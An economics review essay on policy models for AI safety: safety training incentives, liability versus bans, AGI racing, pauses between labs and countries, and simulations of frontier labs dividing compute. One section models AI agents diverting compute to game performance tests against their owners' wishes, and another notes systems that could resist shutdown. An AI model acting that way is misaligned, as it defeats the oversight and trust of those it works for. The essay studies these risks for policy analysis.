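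If the firms do some of this training themselves, the total amount behind each firm's product is

(β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1+β))

where b measures what accidents cost a firm, A is how much a firm's profit rises when its unit costs fall, λ is the price of training and β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as training increases.

Competition makes safety more valuable to each firm because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. For the industry as a whole, these captured sales largely cancel out. In the model, if five firms sell products with a similarity of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), a cost reduction is worth about 2.3 times as much to the firm that makes it as it would be if all five shared their profits. Competing firms therefore do more safety training than they would if they coordinated. Adding more rivals can still reduce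 safety, because each firm sells less and has fewer accidents to prevent. In this example, a cost reduction is worth about a third less to each firm when there are five firms than when there are two.

The provider's training protects every firm's product, so it may be the cheapest way to improve safety. But the provider bargains with each firm separately and receives only part of the benefit. Together, the firms might be willing to pay for more training, but none has a reason to pay on behalf of the others. The provider invests more if it charges a flat subscription than if it charges by usage.

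A minimum safety standard for the firms' products raises safety if it is stricter than what the firms would have chosen. An audit of the provider's model may not raise safety, because firms that add training of their own cut it by as much as the provider's contribution rises. Total training increases only when the provider alone does more than the firms wanted.

Fines raise the cost of an accident, b, and subsidies lower the price of training, λ. If β is 1, doubling b or halving λ raises total training by about 41 percent and makes accidents about 29 percent rarer. Fines reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI, whereas subsidies cost public money. A subsidy also has to go to whoever determines total training, which is the firms if they are adding their own training and the provider if they have stopped.

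This model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risk, and it assumes that the regulator enforces its rules perfectly. Where firms in the model invest "too much" in safety, this means more than the level that maximises industry profit, not more than would be best for the people accidents harm.

### When the loss falls on everyone

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* adds a loss that falls on all firms at once. The firms' AI agents can use computing capacity for useful work or divert it to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without doing the work the test is supposed to measure. The agents' objective combines the firm's profit with the score on this task, and the owners can't enforce how the agents use the capacity.

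Falling wages limit how much capacity the agents divert. If agents throughout the economy divert capacity, firms have less useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they want to hire fewer people and wages fall. Lower wages make each additional unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents more reason to do it.

This restraint weakens if diversion also makes a common loss more likely. Such a loss would reduce profits but not test scores, so useful work becomes less attractive as the risk rises. The same economy may then settle into a state with low diversion and high profits, or into one where diversion is high and the risk it creates encourages the agents to continue.

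Each owner takes the common risk as given, so the market may build too much AI capacity. A tax on capacity, the obvious remedy, can make things worse. In an example with two industries, software and consumer devices, more AI in the device industry makes software relatively scarce. Software becomes more expensive, useful work in that industry pays better, and total diversion falls. A small charge on AI capacity raises welfare in one of the two industries and lowers it in the other.

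Verification makes diversion less attractive to the agents, but spending more on it does not necessarily help either. If every firm spends more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly restores the incentive to divert. However, a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can raise welfare without reducing useful production. A rule requiring every developer to spend a minimum share on safety would produce roughly this shift.

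The paper estimates the size of these effects using parameter values generated by leading AI models. The central values lead to a single outcome with little diversion, but losses are much larger in adverse scenarios. Because the values are informed guesses, the estimates provide little evidence about how well market discipline works in practice.

### Two research paths and an unknown harm

Fines and taxes require someone to know what is harmful. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) studies a regulator who does not know this in advance. In the model, two technologies, A and B, can each serve the whole economy, although A suits some industries better and B suits others. Each successful round of research raises a technology's quality by Δ. Each technology has the same probability μ, at most one half, of causing harm of size δ. Research takes place in two rounds, and industries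 choose a technology after each one.

Harm becomes visible only when industries use the technology, and it is more likely to appear if more of them do. Suppose μ, the initial probability that A is harmful, is 40 percent. It falls to 25 percent if half of all industries use A and no harm appears, and to zero if all of them use it without harm.

Without regulation, scientists ignore the harm and favour whichever technology is ahead. Buyers will want an improvement to the leading technology whatever happens to the other, whereas an improvement to the lagging technology can at best make it competitive. Too many scientists work on the leading technology because they respond to the average reward for doing so, which is more than one additional scientist contributes.

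Gans finds that a regulator should sometimes direct most research to a technology already known to be harmful instead of spreading research more evenly, and calls this "doubling down". Suppose that research on A succeeds in the first round, research on B fails, and A turns out to be harmful. Let each step of quality add 10 to a technology's value and the harm subtract 12. A is not worth using in its current form, but another success would raise its value to 20, or 8 after subtracting the harm. A first success with B would be worth 10 minus the expected harm. If B has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, its expected value is 8.8 and most research should go to B. If the chance is 25 percent, the value is only 7 and most research should go to A. In general, A should get more than half of the scientists if μ, the probability that B is harmful, is above (δ − Δ)/δ, where δ is the harm and Δ is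 the value of a quality step. In this example, the threshold is one sixth.

The argument for doubling down on the leading approach requires harm to stay the same as the technology improves. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, focus on the case where harm grows in proportion to quality. Each improvement then increases benefit and harm in the same proportion, so a technology that is not worth using never becomes worth using. This seems the better assumption for severe AI risks because, as they point out, more capable systems would do more damage through misuse or loss of control. Doubling down is easier to defend if the additional research is safety research, which reduces the harm itself.

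### Why liability often beats a ban

Gans compares four policies that a government could apply to a technology once it has proved harmful. They are a ban on research, a ban on use, a tax equal to the harm, and liability, under which those who use or sell the technology pay for harm after it occurs.

A ban on research does worst because firms can keep using the existing harmful version. The example continues with a 25 percent chance that B is harmful. If research on B succeeds, the expected net benefit across all industries is 3.5 with a ban on using A, but only about 1.9 with a ban on researching it. If research on B fails, the net benefit is zero with the ban on use, and there is a loss of 1 with the ban on research.

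A tax does at least as well as a ban on use. Firms can still adopt A if its benefits grow to exceed the tax, so scientists have a reason to improve it. But Gans assumes that a government can tax only harm it has already established. The tax then falls only on users of A, even though B may be harmful too.

Liability covers both technologies, because users of B also expect to pay if it causes harm. Suppose research has raised A's quality to 20 and B's to 10. The best outcome is for 53 percent of industries to use A. With the tax, only 44 percent do, and with liability, about 52 percent. Liability falls slightly short because firms can't pay more in damages than the technology earns. (One formula in the working paper appears to have a reversed sign, which would contradict its own ranking of liability above the tax.)

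This ranking applies when a technology's harm is greater than the value of one step of progress but less than the value of two. If the harm exceeds the value of the improved technology, nobody should use the technology, and Gans accepts that the case for a ban becomes stronger. An AI system with a substantial chance of ending civilisation would belong in this category. Learning from use also helps little if the first clear evidence of harm is a catastrophe.

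Large harms also weaken liability because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the developer expects to pay at most $10 billion. Liability then gives it only 1 percent of the incentive it should have.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that well-designed liability can prevent unsafe releases. The same failure to align an AI system can cause either a smaller disaster or an existential one, and the developer does not know in advance which it would cause. If the prospect of paying for a smaller disaster deters the release, it also prevents the existential one. This works only if disasters that the developer could pay for are likely and expensive enough to affect its decision.

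Liability may also discourage useful research. In a companion paper on how fast society should adopt AI, Gans (2024) cites a 2022 study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability.

### Does waiting teach anything?

In Gans's main model, harm appears only through use, so society learns nothing by delaying adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman instead assume that society can learn about a new technology's dangers just by waiting. They conclude that adoption should be gradual and should usually speed up over time. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly.

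Suppose, for example, that a new technology has a 30 percent chance of being harmful. Each unit of output brings a net benefit of 1 if the technology is harmless and a net loss of 1 if it is harmful. Society can adopt it now or in a year, can't reverse adoption, and will know by next year whether it is harmful. Output is one unit this year and grows by either 10 or 50 percent by next year.

| | 10 percent growth | 50 percent growth |
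|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Wait a year, learning without use | 0.77 | 1.05 |
| Wait a year, learning only through use | 0.44 | 0.60 |

Adopting immediately is better when growth is slow, but waiting is better when growth is fast, because most of the benefit and possible damage then lie in the future and it is worth giving up this year's output to avoid a mistake. But if society learns only by using the technology, waiting is always worse. If society could also abandon the technology after a year of use, adopting now would be worth 1.45 with fast growth, which makes a reversible trial the best choice.

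Gans also considers "lab learning", in which research can reveal harm before anyone uses the technology. This gives society a reason to delay adoption and to prioritise research that looks for harm, such as tests of AI models before release. Gans's disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman therefore depends on how much such tests reveal and how easily society can withdraw a system once people rely on it. A limited release can reveal everyday errors and still be reversed, but if a system could resist being shut down, a limited release may not reveal the danger and may be impossible to reverse.

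Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms adopt a risky technology inefficiently because they do not bear all the damage it causes. A single rule for all industries helps but is generally not enough, since the gap between private and social damage varies across industries. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy while increasing the profits of social media companies. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* summarises their proposal as a tax on machine learning and restrictions on its use in particular sectors. The restrictions would also affect research by reducing the market for the riskiest applications.

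### When rivals are racing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the risk of a catastrophe if it wins. When the same total resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Standard contest models show the same tendency. When identical firms compete for a fixed prize and their chances of winning are proportional to their spending, two firms spend half the prize's value in total, and five spend 80 percent.

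Above a certain number of firms, AGI becomes a bad bet for each of them, but they all race to build it anyway. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it lowers the risk of an AGI catastrophe when the number of firms is below this cutoff and raises the risk when the number is above it. Restricting computing power could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated market. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates the size of the racing effect and applies its model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026.

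In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, firms also release AI as soon as possible, even though they expect to lose money on average, because only the winner gains much. Verifying one another's research slows this race during development but destabilizes the final stage, when one firm may try to break away and win.

Other models reach different conclusions about whether more firms make matters worse. Polborn (2025), in *Competitively Irresponsible*, finds that two rivals are enough to create the danger and that adding more makes everyone less reckless. All players choose the same level of risky activity, and only the most reckless player determines which levels are possible. In that model, merging five developers into two would not make AI safer. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can lead firms to release AI too early when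 being first is a large advantage, especially if their technologies are similar. It can also lead them to release AI too late when each hopes to learn from a rival's experiments. The case for fewer developers therefore depends on assumptions about the race that nobody has yet confirmed.

### When firms pause together

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose how fast to advance, while safety improves at a constant rate regardless of what they do. Both firms risk a catastrophe whenever the more advanced one is ahead of what safety research can handle. A catastrophe would end both firms' profits, so each has a selfish reason to slow down, but each also earns more if it is more advanced than its rival.

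Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by roughly 20 percent and lowers its rival's by roughly 10 percent. Suppose also that safety advances half as fast as capabilities could, and that the hazard is the same at any distance beyond the safe level. The model's formulas then divide hazards into three ranges.

| Hazard beyond the safe level | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 5 percent a year | Firms race, because racing alone pays better than advancing safely together |
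| From 5 to 10 percent a year | Firms may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects the other to do |
| Above 10 percent a year | Unconditional racing can't last, because even a leader whose rival never slows down gains from a pause |

A hazard of 4 percent a year is therefore too low to make these firms cooperate, although it adds up to a 55 percent risk over 20 years. The firms count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would slow down at lower hazards.

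In the middle range, a firm can't end the race by slowing down on its own. In one numerical example, the leader earns about 1.5 percent less by waiting than by racing if its rival races regardless. Waiting gives the leader a brief period of safety, but it then loses its advantage and faces the same race as before. But if both firms expect restraint, the same pause leads to permanently safe development.

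Faster safety research makes this restraint easier to sustain. If safety advanced 90 percent as fast as capabilities could, firms that held capabilities to the pace of safety would give up little growth, and the two thresholds in the table would fall to 1 and 2 percent. A subsidy for safety research could therefore reduce risk both by making systems safer and by reducing the reward for racing. But in a version of the model where the hazard grows with the distance beyond the safe level, racing remains possible even if safety advances almost as fast as capabilities could.

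Secrecy has the opposite effect. If firms see each other's progress only when they release models, a firm can race unnoticed until its next release. With a six-month delay and the numbers in the table, it could gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed development before its rival responded. At intermediate hazards, cooperation survives only if this delay is short enough. Outside evaluators who track models during development could shorten the delay.

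### Why helping one firm can reduce safety

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) shows how a government could make a disaster more likely by trying to help a responsible developer win the AI race. In the model, firms buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A more capable system may be harder to make safe. The parameter θ is the percentage by which a firm's odds of avoiding a disaster fall when performance rises by 1 percent and safety spending stays the same.

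Suppose safety and performance each improve with the square root of the compute devoted to them. If a firm doubles the compute it devotes to each, its odds of avoiding a disaster improve by 19 percent when θ is 0.5 but fall by 29 percent when θ is 2. Making compute more expensive for everyone therefore improves those odds in this example only if θ is above 1.

A moderate discount for one firm can reduce safety because the firm spends part of it on performance and its rival neglects safety to keep up. A very large discount increases safety because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured firm can concentrate on safety. This second result assumes that the favoured firm cares only about winning. If it also benefits from a more capable system once it has no serious competitors, it may not become so cautious.

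The effect of a subsidy also depends on which firm receives it. If safety and performance conflict strongly, subsidising the more productive developer is usually better than subsidising its weaker rival, although subsidising neither may be better still. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising a developer improves safety when it thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival thinks it is. If the two developers differ only slightly, the subsidy often does harm. If the more cautious developer would suffer more from a disaster, subsidising the less cautious one may be better, because it would otherwise cut more corners.

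Jensen and colleagues tested these claims at many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them in general. They also studied the effect of cheaper compute that can be used for any purpose. A subsidy restricted to safety research would avoid part of the problem, provided the developer did not respond by moving its own money from safety to capabilities.

### Comparing four instruments

A government could subsidise safety research, tax capabilities research, make developers liable for harm or require them to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety. These instruments differ most in what the government has to observe to apply them.

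| Instrument | What the government must observe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research subsidy | Which projects are safety research | Developers may cut their own safety spending or relabel other work |
| Tax on capabilities | The amount of AI use or compute, and the harm it is likely to cause | A poor estimate of harm can favour the wrong technology |
| Liability | Harm that has occurred, and who caused it | Developers can't pay for a catastrophe |
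| Mandated share | Total compute, and how much of it serves safety | Developers can meet the quota with work of little value |

A subsidy's main advantage is that it needs no estimate of harm, but in the market-incentives model it can easily replace private spending. If a government pays for safety training that firms would have bought anyway, the firms buy less and total safety may not change. Public money has more effect when it goes to research with a low private share, such as safeguards against misuse.

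A tax on capabilities requires the most knowledge. When harm is uncertain, the ideal tax in Gans's model depends on how good both technologies, A and B, turn out to be, so the government can set it correctly only after the research is finished. A tax equal to A's full harm is too high if B may also be harmful and goes untaxed. In some cases the best tax on A is zero, even though A is known to do harm.

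Gans also shows that a correct tax on expected harm can be enough to direct research properly, given a particular relationship between research effort and success. This seems to conflict with the climate economics result that a tax works better with a research subsidy. The main difference is that Gans studies the final round of research, in which discoveries no longer help later inventors. AI research will keep building on today's discoveries, so the argument for a separate subsidy still applies.

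Liability leaves the estimate of harm to developers, who usually know more about their systems than the government does. It suits failures that a court can trace to one company and that the company can afford to pay for. A mandated share does not depend on what the company can pay, and it works before any harm occurs. But it applies to every developer, whether or not its technology is dangerous, and a government can measure compute more easily than the quality of the research done with it. The instruments therefore partly complement one another. Liability discourages ordinary failures, while a subsidy or a mandated share supports work on disasters for which nobody could collect damages.

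### If only one firm or country acts

A developer that shifts resources to safety on its own may lose less than it fears. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. Suppose two equal firms spend all their compute on performance, which grows with the square root of the compute spent on it, and one of them then moves a fifth of its compute to safety. Its performance falls by about 11 percent and its chance of winning falls from 50 to 47 percent. But if the more advanced firm always won, the same shift would reduce that chance to zero. How much a developer loses by acting alone therefore depends heavily on whether a firm that is slightly behind can still succeed in the AI market.

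The direct benefit of one developer reducing its risk is also limited if every developer can cause a disaster. If two developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing one, the total risk is 19 percent. If one of them halves its risk, the total falls only to 14.5 percent. With five such developers, the same change lowers the total from about 41 to 38 percent.

When one developer becomes more cautious, its rivals' responses may add to the benefit or undo it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that commitment devices can improve welfare in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, one firm's credible commitment to a more cautious approach should lead competitors to slow down, and a public AI project that puts safety first could have a similar effect. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, whether a rival slows down depends on the hazard and on what the rival expects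 in return. In Polborn's model, a cautious developer can't change much while a more reckless one sets the pace. A public promise is therefore worth more if outsiders can verify it and if the developer would lose a lot by breaking it.

The choice of instrument matters more for a country acting alone than under a common rule. A tax on capabilities or a mandated share raises domestic developers' costs, and customers and researchers may move abroad, much as a carbon tax in one region can move dirty production to another. Strict liability has a similar effect if foreign developers can serve the same customers from outside the courts' reach. A subsidy for safety research does not put domestic developers at a disadvantage, and foreign developers can use the results if the researchers publish them. However, the country would need an agreement with its rivals, or rules for any company that sells AI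 in its market, to get foreign developers to adopt safeguards that mainly protect outsiders.

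## Simulations of how a frontier lab divides its compute

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University, considers a government rule that makes developers use a minimum share of their compute for safety. It examines whether that compute should be taken from serving customers or from capabilities research. The paper is the closest existing work to a calibrated model of steering a lab's research toward safety. Three companion papers from 2026 use the same simulated lab to study competition, international agreements and limits on risk.

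Researchers in the four papers never choose between safety and capabilities by comparing profits. Either a regulator sets the safety share or Gan holds it fixed, so the simulations cannot show a tipping point. They can show how much danger a shift toward safety would remove, even if the shift lasted only a year.

### Compute, capability and safety knowledge

The simulation covers "takeoff", the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At the start, the lab puts 50 percent of its compute into capabilities research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. If it keeps these shares, which Gan calls "full speed", takeoff lasts 18 months.

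An index of capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 during takeoff. Its pace is

pace of F = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

K is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capabilities research. The exponent ε measures how strongly progress responds to research compute. Gan sets it to 0.5, so quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress. The function φ(F) is the research productivity of a model with capability F. It rises tenfold over the period because better models do AI research faster. At full speed, the lab therefore takes 15 months to cover the first half of the index and three to cover the second.

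Compute growth limits how much the lab can lengthen takeoff by devoting a smaller share of its compute to capabilities. If the lab halves that share to 25 percent, takeoff lasts about 22 months instead of 18. Without compute growth, it would last more than 25 months.

The stock of safety knowledge, S, grows each month by

0.086 × [0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05)]

where s is the safety share. Half of the learning at the usual 5 percent share needs no dedicated compute, since a lab also learns by studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share speeds up learning by about a fifth, and moving all compute into safety research less than triples it.

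The hazard depends on both stocks:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace of F] × e^(−S)

The two terms in the brackets are the state risk of the model in use and the transition risk of training a stronger one. Safety knowledge lowers both by the same proportion and never goes out of date, so a month of safety research at the usual share cuts all later hazard by about 8 percent. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. At full speed its probability is 75 percent, and three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months.

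### Customers or capabilities research

Gan's regulator minimises the probability of catastrophe under two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during takeoff, or about two months' worth. No level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

Taking the compute from customers doesn't change when each capability arrives, but taking it from capabilities research slows progress. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, although the lab also spends longer exposed to the models it already has. Customers also lose out, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that will be freed from capabilities research when takeoff ends.

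Suppose the lab has raised safety research to 14.8 percent of its compute by taking compute only from customers. Moving one more percentage point into safety removes 25 percent more hazard if it comes from capabilities research than if it comes from customers, but taking it from capabilities research also delays the end of takeoff by about three days. The loss from that delay depends on what Gan calls the value of finishing, which is the services customers gain if takeoff ends a month earlier.

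| Customers' share of compute after takeoff | Hazard removed per unit of lost services, if customers pay | Hazard removed per unit of lost services, if capabilities research pays | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 45 percent | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capabilities research |

In the first row, customers can immediately use all the compute that capabilities research releases, so delay loses a lot of value. In the second, they can't use any of it. Taking compute for safety from either source loses the same value when customers receive 63.5 percent of compute after takeoff. In this example, customers receive 35.2 percent during takeoff. The value of services is the square root of the compute behind them, so the increase to 63.5 percent makes services 34 percent more valuable. If finishing takeoff raises their value by less than that, slowing capabilities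 research to fund safety loses less value than using the other source.

The threshold depends heavily on assumptions that are hard to check. If capabilities research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, as one lab's 2026 accounts suggest it may, slowing that research is the smaller sacrifice however much compute customers can use. The same is true if customers may lose more than about 30 percent of their services, because each further cut hurts them more than the last.

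The result depends most on how customers value additional compute. Replacing the square root with a power of 0.75 lowers the threshold to 43 percent. A power of 0.25 raises it to 240 percent, so the lab should always move some compute away from capabilities research. Gan cites estimates of the demand for AI models that imply an even lower power, at least in the short run. That evidence favours slowing capabilities research, contrary to the answer in the main example.

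### Why safety work comes first

Timing matters more than the source of the compute when the service budget is small. Every rule in this table except full speed uses the same 11.5 percent budget.

| Rule | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed | 75.0% |
| Constant safety share of 14.8 percent, taken from customers | 57.7% |
| Safety share of 25.8 percent for the first 12 months, then 5 percent, taken from customers | 52.1% |
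| Safety share that changes in twelve stages, taken from customers | 51.0% |
| Twelve stages, with cuts to capabilities research also allowed | 50.1–51.0% |

The best customer-funded rule starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and cuts that share back to 5 percent by the middle of the capability index. Allowing cuts to capabilities research improves the result by 0.9 percentage points if customers can't use the compute released after takeoff, and by almost nothing if they can. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the customer-funded rule lowers it to 14 percent. The rule removes almost half of the cumulative hazard in both cases.

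The one-year rule in the third row raises the safety share only temporarily. By the time the share returns to its starting level, the additional research has cut all later hazard by almost half, according to the formulas above. Most of the danger still lies ahead at that point, so the benefit continues after the rule ends.

In these simulations, safety research done early protects against more of the hazard than research done later, and it takes less value away from customers. By month 15, a given share of compute is worth about four times as much to customers as at the start, because total compute has grown and the models are better. But that share still produces only as much knowledge when used for safety research as it did at the start.

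The growth models of Jones and Aschenbrenner shift resources toward safety later, as people become richer and care less about additional consumption, while Gan's regulator gives services the same weight at every date. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with takeoff, so knowledge gained near the end is of little use. The danger in the growth models has no fixed end.

The assumption that a fixed share of compute always yields the same amount of learning is harder to defend. A 5 percent share is eight times as much compute at the end of takeoff as at the start. If learning grew with the square root of the compute spent, customers' growing use of compute would no longer be a reason to start early, though improving models and the shrinking danger ahead still would be. Gan also assumes that AI makes capabilities research ten times as productive but safety research no more productive. Starting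 later can be better only if safety research becomes more than about three times as productive during takeoff, and even that may not be enough.

Slowing capabilities research helps more when the service budget is larger. If customers may lose 69 percent of their services, the best rule that takes compute only from customers leaves a 30 percent probability of catastrophe. Rules that also slow capabilities research lower it to 21 percent if customers can use the released compute and to 14.5 percent if they can't. These rules make most of their cuts to capabilities research early, when a delay gives safety researchers more time before every later level and the existing models are still fairly safe.

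*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tests an extreme version of this approach. The lab puts all its compute into safety research for a year. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then follow the full-speed path of capabilities research with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and keep the rest in safety research. This leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as in Gan's main estimate. But customers get nothing for 30 months, which few companies could survive. In the model, this is a loss of only 13 percent of five years' services because the services grow so fast afterwards.

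### When safety work also advances capability

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan models the spillover from safety to capabilities research by counting each unit of safety compute as a fifth of a unit of capabilities research. When the lab gives safety a constant 14.5 percent of its compute, taken from what would otherwise serve customers, the spillover raises the probability of catastrophe only from 58.1 to 58.7 percent.

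Faster progress leaves less time to learn, but it brings customers better models sooner, so they lose less. A regulator who knew about the spillover could use that gain for more safety research and reach a probability about 5.4 points lower. Misjudging the spillover therefore does more harm than misjudging most other features of safety research. In the ten versions of the model without a spillover, a rule fixed in advance comes within 0.3 points of the best constant split that Gan finds for each version.

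These figures assume that the work produces its full amount of safety knowledge, which relabelled capabilities research would not.

### What competition does to a safety requirement

A single lab that follows orders has no reason to undo the regulator's rule. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* instead models three labs that choose their own capabilities shares. Each is more likely to win a commercial prize if it finishes earlier. A catastrophe at one lab ruins all three, but each lab counts only its own losses. The labs race at full speed, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent.

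Suppose the government requires every lab to put 25 percent of its compute into safety. The labs respond by moving all their remaining compute into capabilities research, which rises from 50 to 75 percent. The probability falls to 53.6 percent. If capabilities research had stayed at 50 percent, the model's formulas would give about 46 percent, so the extra capabilities research undoes roughly a quarter of the reduction.

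This response is probably too strong, because the labs in the model earn nothing from serving customers during takeoff, and real labs need that revenue. Still, the example shows why a safety requirement may work better with a limit on capabilities research. Without that limit, a lab can meet the requirement with compute taken from customers and devote even more to racing.

A common limit chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff would cut capabilities research to 0.06 percent of compute. Takeoff would last 69 months, with a 6 percent probability of catastrophe. If the delay could not exceed 12 months, the best common limit would leave a 47 percent probability of catastrophe. If only one lab adopted the 0.06 percent share, its rivals would cut their own shares from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe would then fall to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as under the 0.06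 percent common limit.

The labs would also slow down if they all published their capabilities findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. In practice, labs publish later and less completely, and publishing would also help foreign rivals.

Gan sets the strength of competition so that the labs choose the 50 percent share assumed at the start, so we can't use the model to estimate how strong competition really is. The model is more useful for showing how differently a safety requirement works when labs can still choose how fast to advance.

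### Agreements between countries

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign rival that starts six months behind. If both countries race, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80 percent. If only the leading country raises its safety share to 25 percent, by taking compute from its customers, the probability falls to 57 percent, provided the first country to finish can end the danger everywhere. If the rival's own takeoff remains dangerous, the probability is instead 99 percent.

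Sharing safety research can help in the second case. If the leading country pauses for as long as it can without losing its lead, but the rival learns nothing from its safety work, the probability is still 94 percent. It falls to 47 percent if the rival adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

The timing of a slowdown also matters more when the leader has a rival. A strict monthly limit on risk slows the leader mainly near the end of takeoff, when models are most dangerous. This gives the rival time to catch up, so two countries may have highly dangerous models at once. The global probability then rises from 80 to 97 percent, even though the limit lowers the danger from the leader's own models. Safety research paid for by customers avoids this problem because it does not delay the leader.

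The two countries could instead agree to pause capabilities research while safety research continues. A 12-month pause lowers the probability to 27 percent if the first country to finish can end the danger. But compute keeps growing during the pause, which makes cheating more effective. A secret programme in the lagging country would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. Inspectors must therefore detect cheating faster and faster, until monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement.

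In Gan's main example, the agreement can last 18.9 months. If both countries commit to doing equal amounts of safety research, it can last 25.5 months, because cooperation becomes safer and cheating less attractive. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months.

These durations depend on Gan's illustrative payoffs, which assume a milder risk from racing than the takeoff scenario does. With the takeoff scenario's risks, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, so it cannot deter the rival. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent, cooperation is worth less and the agreement fails almost immediately. The result that a pause becomes harder to enforce as compute grows is more reliable than any of the dates.

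### How much the assumptions matter

A worked example by one forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, is the source of the 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent probability, and the judgment that strict outside safety assessments would lower that probability to 40 percent. Gan treats those assessments as a 12-month pause and works backwards to estimate the productivity of safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges that nobody has measured how far safety research reduces the hazard.

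If the pause lowered the probability only to 50 percent, the best rule that takes safety compute from customers would leave it at 58 percent instead of 51. If the pause lowered it to 30 percent, the rule would leave it at 43 percent. In the next table, the underlying danger of each model stays fixed and one other assumption changes at a time. The last column shows the effect of giving safety a constant 14.5 percent of compute, taken from customers.

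| Assumption | Probability at full speed | Probability with the higher safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| Safety research is half as productive | 93.5% | 88.4% |
| The earliest safety knowledge loses half its effect by the end of takeoff | 87.4% | 77.1% |
| A quarter of the final models' state risk remains after takeoff | 95.6% | 84.7% |
| All of the final models' state risk remains after takeoff | 99.98% | 99.3% |

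In the last two rows, the remaining danger fades as safety research continues at its usual share. The main example assumes that the danger disappears at once, as it might if highly capable AI under human control helped make its successors safe. In that case, a one-year tilt can carry society through most of the dangerous period. If the danger continues long after takeoff, knowledge from that year still helps, but survival depends much more on how much safety research the lab does afterwards. Gan assumes that amount is 5 percent of compute, so the model can't show whether the earlier tilt would lead a lab to choose more.

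## Measured responses of research to market size, prices and subsidies

How strongly research responds to rewards determines whether developers would choose more safety research if it paid better. Economists have measured this response in medicine, energy and car making. They usually express it as an elasticity, the percentage change in new inventions when the size of a market or a price changes by 1 percent. If the elasticity is 0.5, a market that grows by 10 percent attracts about 5 percent more inventions.

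### Ageing patients and new drugs

A large market attracts research, but a good new drug also creates a large market, so comparing sales with inventions doesn't show how much market size affects research. Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), avoid this problem by using changes in the age of the American population, which drug companies do not control. They worked out how much people of each age spend on each category of drug and held that pattern fixed. As the baby boomers aged, the potential market shrank for drugs that young people take and grew for drugs that middle-aged people take. Acemoglu and Linn then counted the drugs in each category that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 1970 and 2000.

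When the potential market was 1 percent larger, companies introduced about 4 percent more non-generic drugs, and 4 to 6 percent more drugs with an active ingredient new to the American market. The potential market reflects only people's ages and incomes, and other data suggest that actual spending rises by about 4 percent for each 1 percent increase in it. Relative to actual spending, the elasticity is therefore about one, so a market twice as large attracts about twice as many new drugs. However, the additional drugs may be less useful than the earlier ones.

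A drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, yet approvals tracked market size in the year of approval or five years after it. Acemoglu and Linn infer that companies anticipate demand 10 to 20 years ahead. Inventors evidently care about distant profits, which supports Greaker and Heggedal's objection to the one-period patent in the 2012 climate model. A credible promise of future demand for AI safety could therefore attract research now.

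### Why other drug studies find a weaker response

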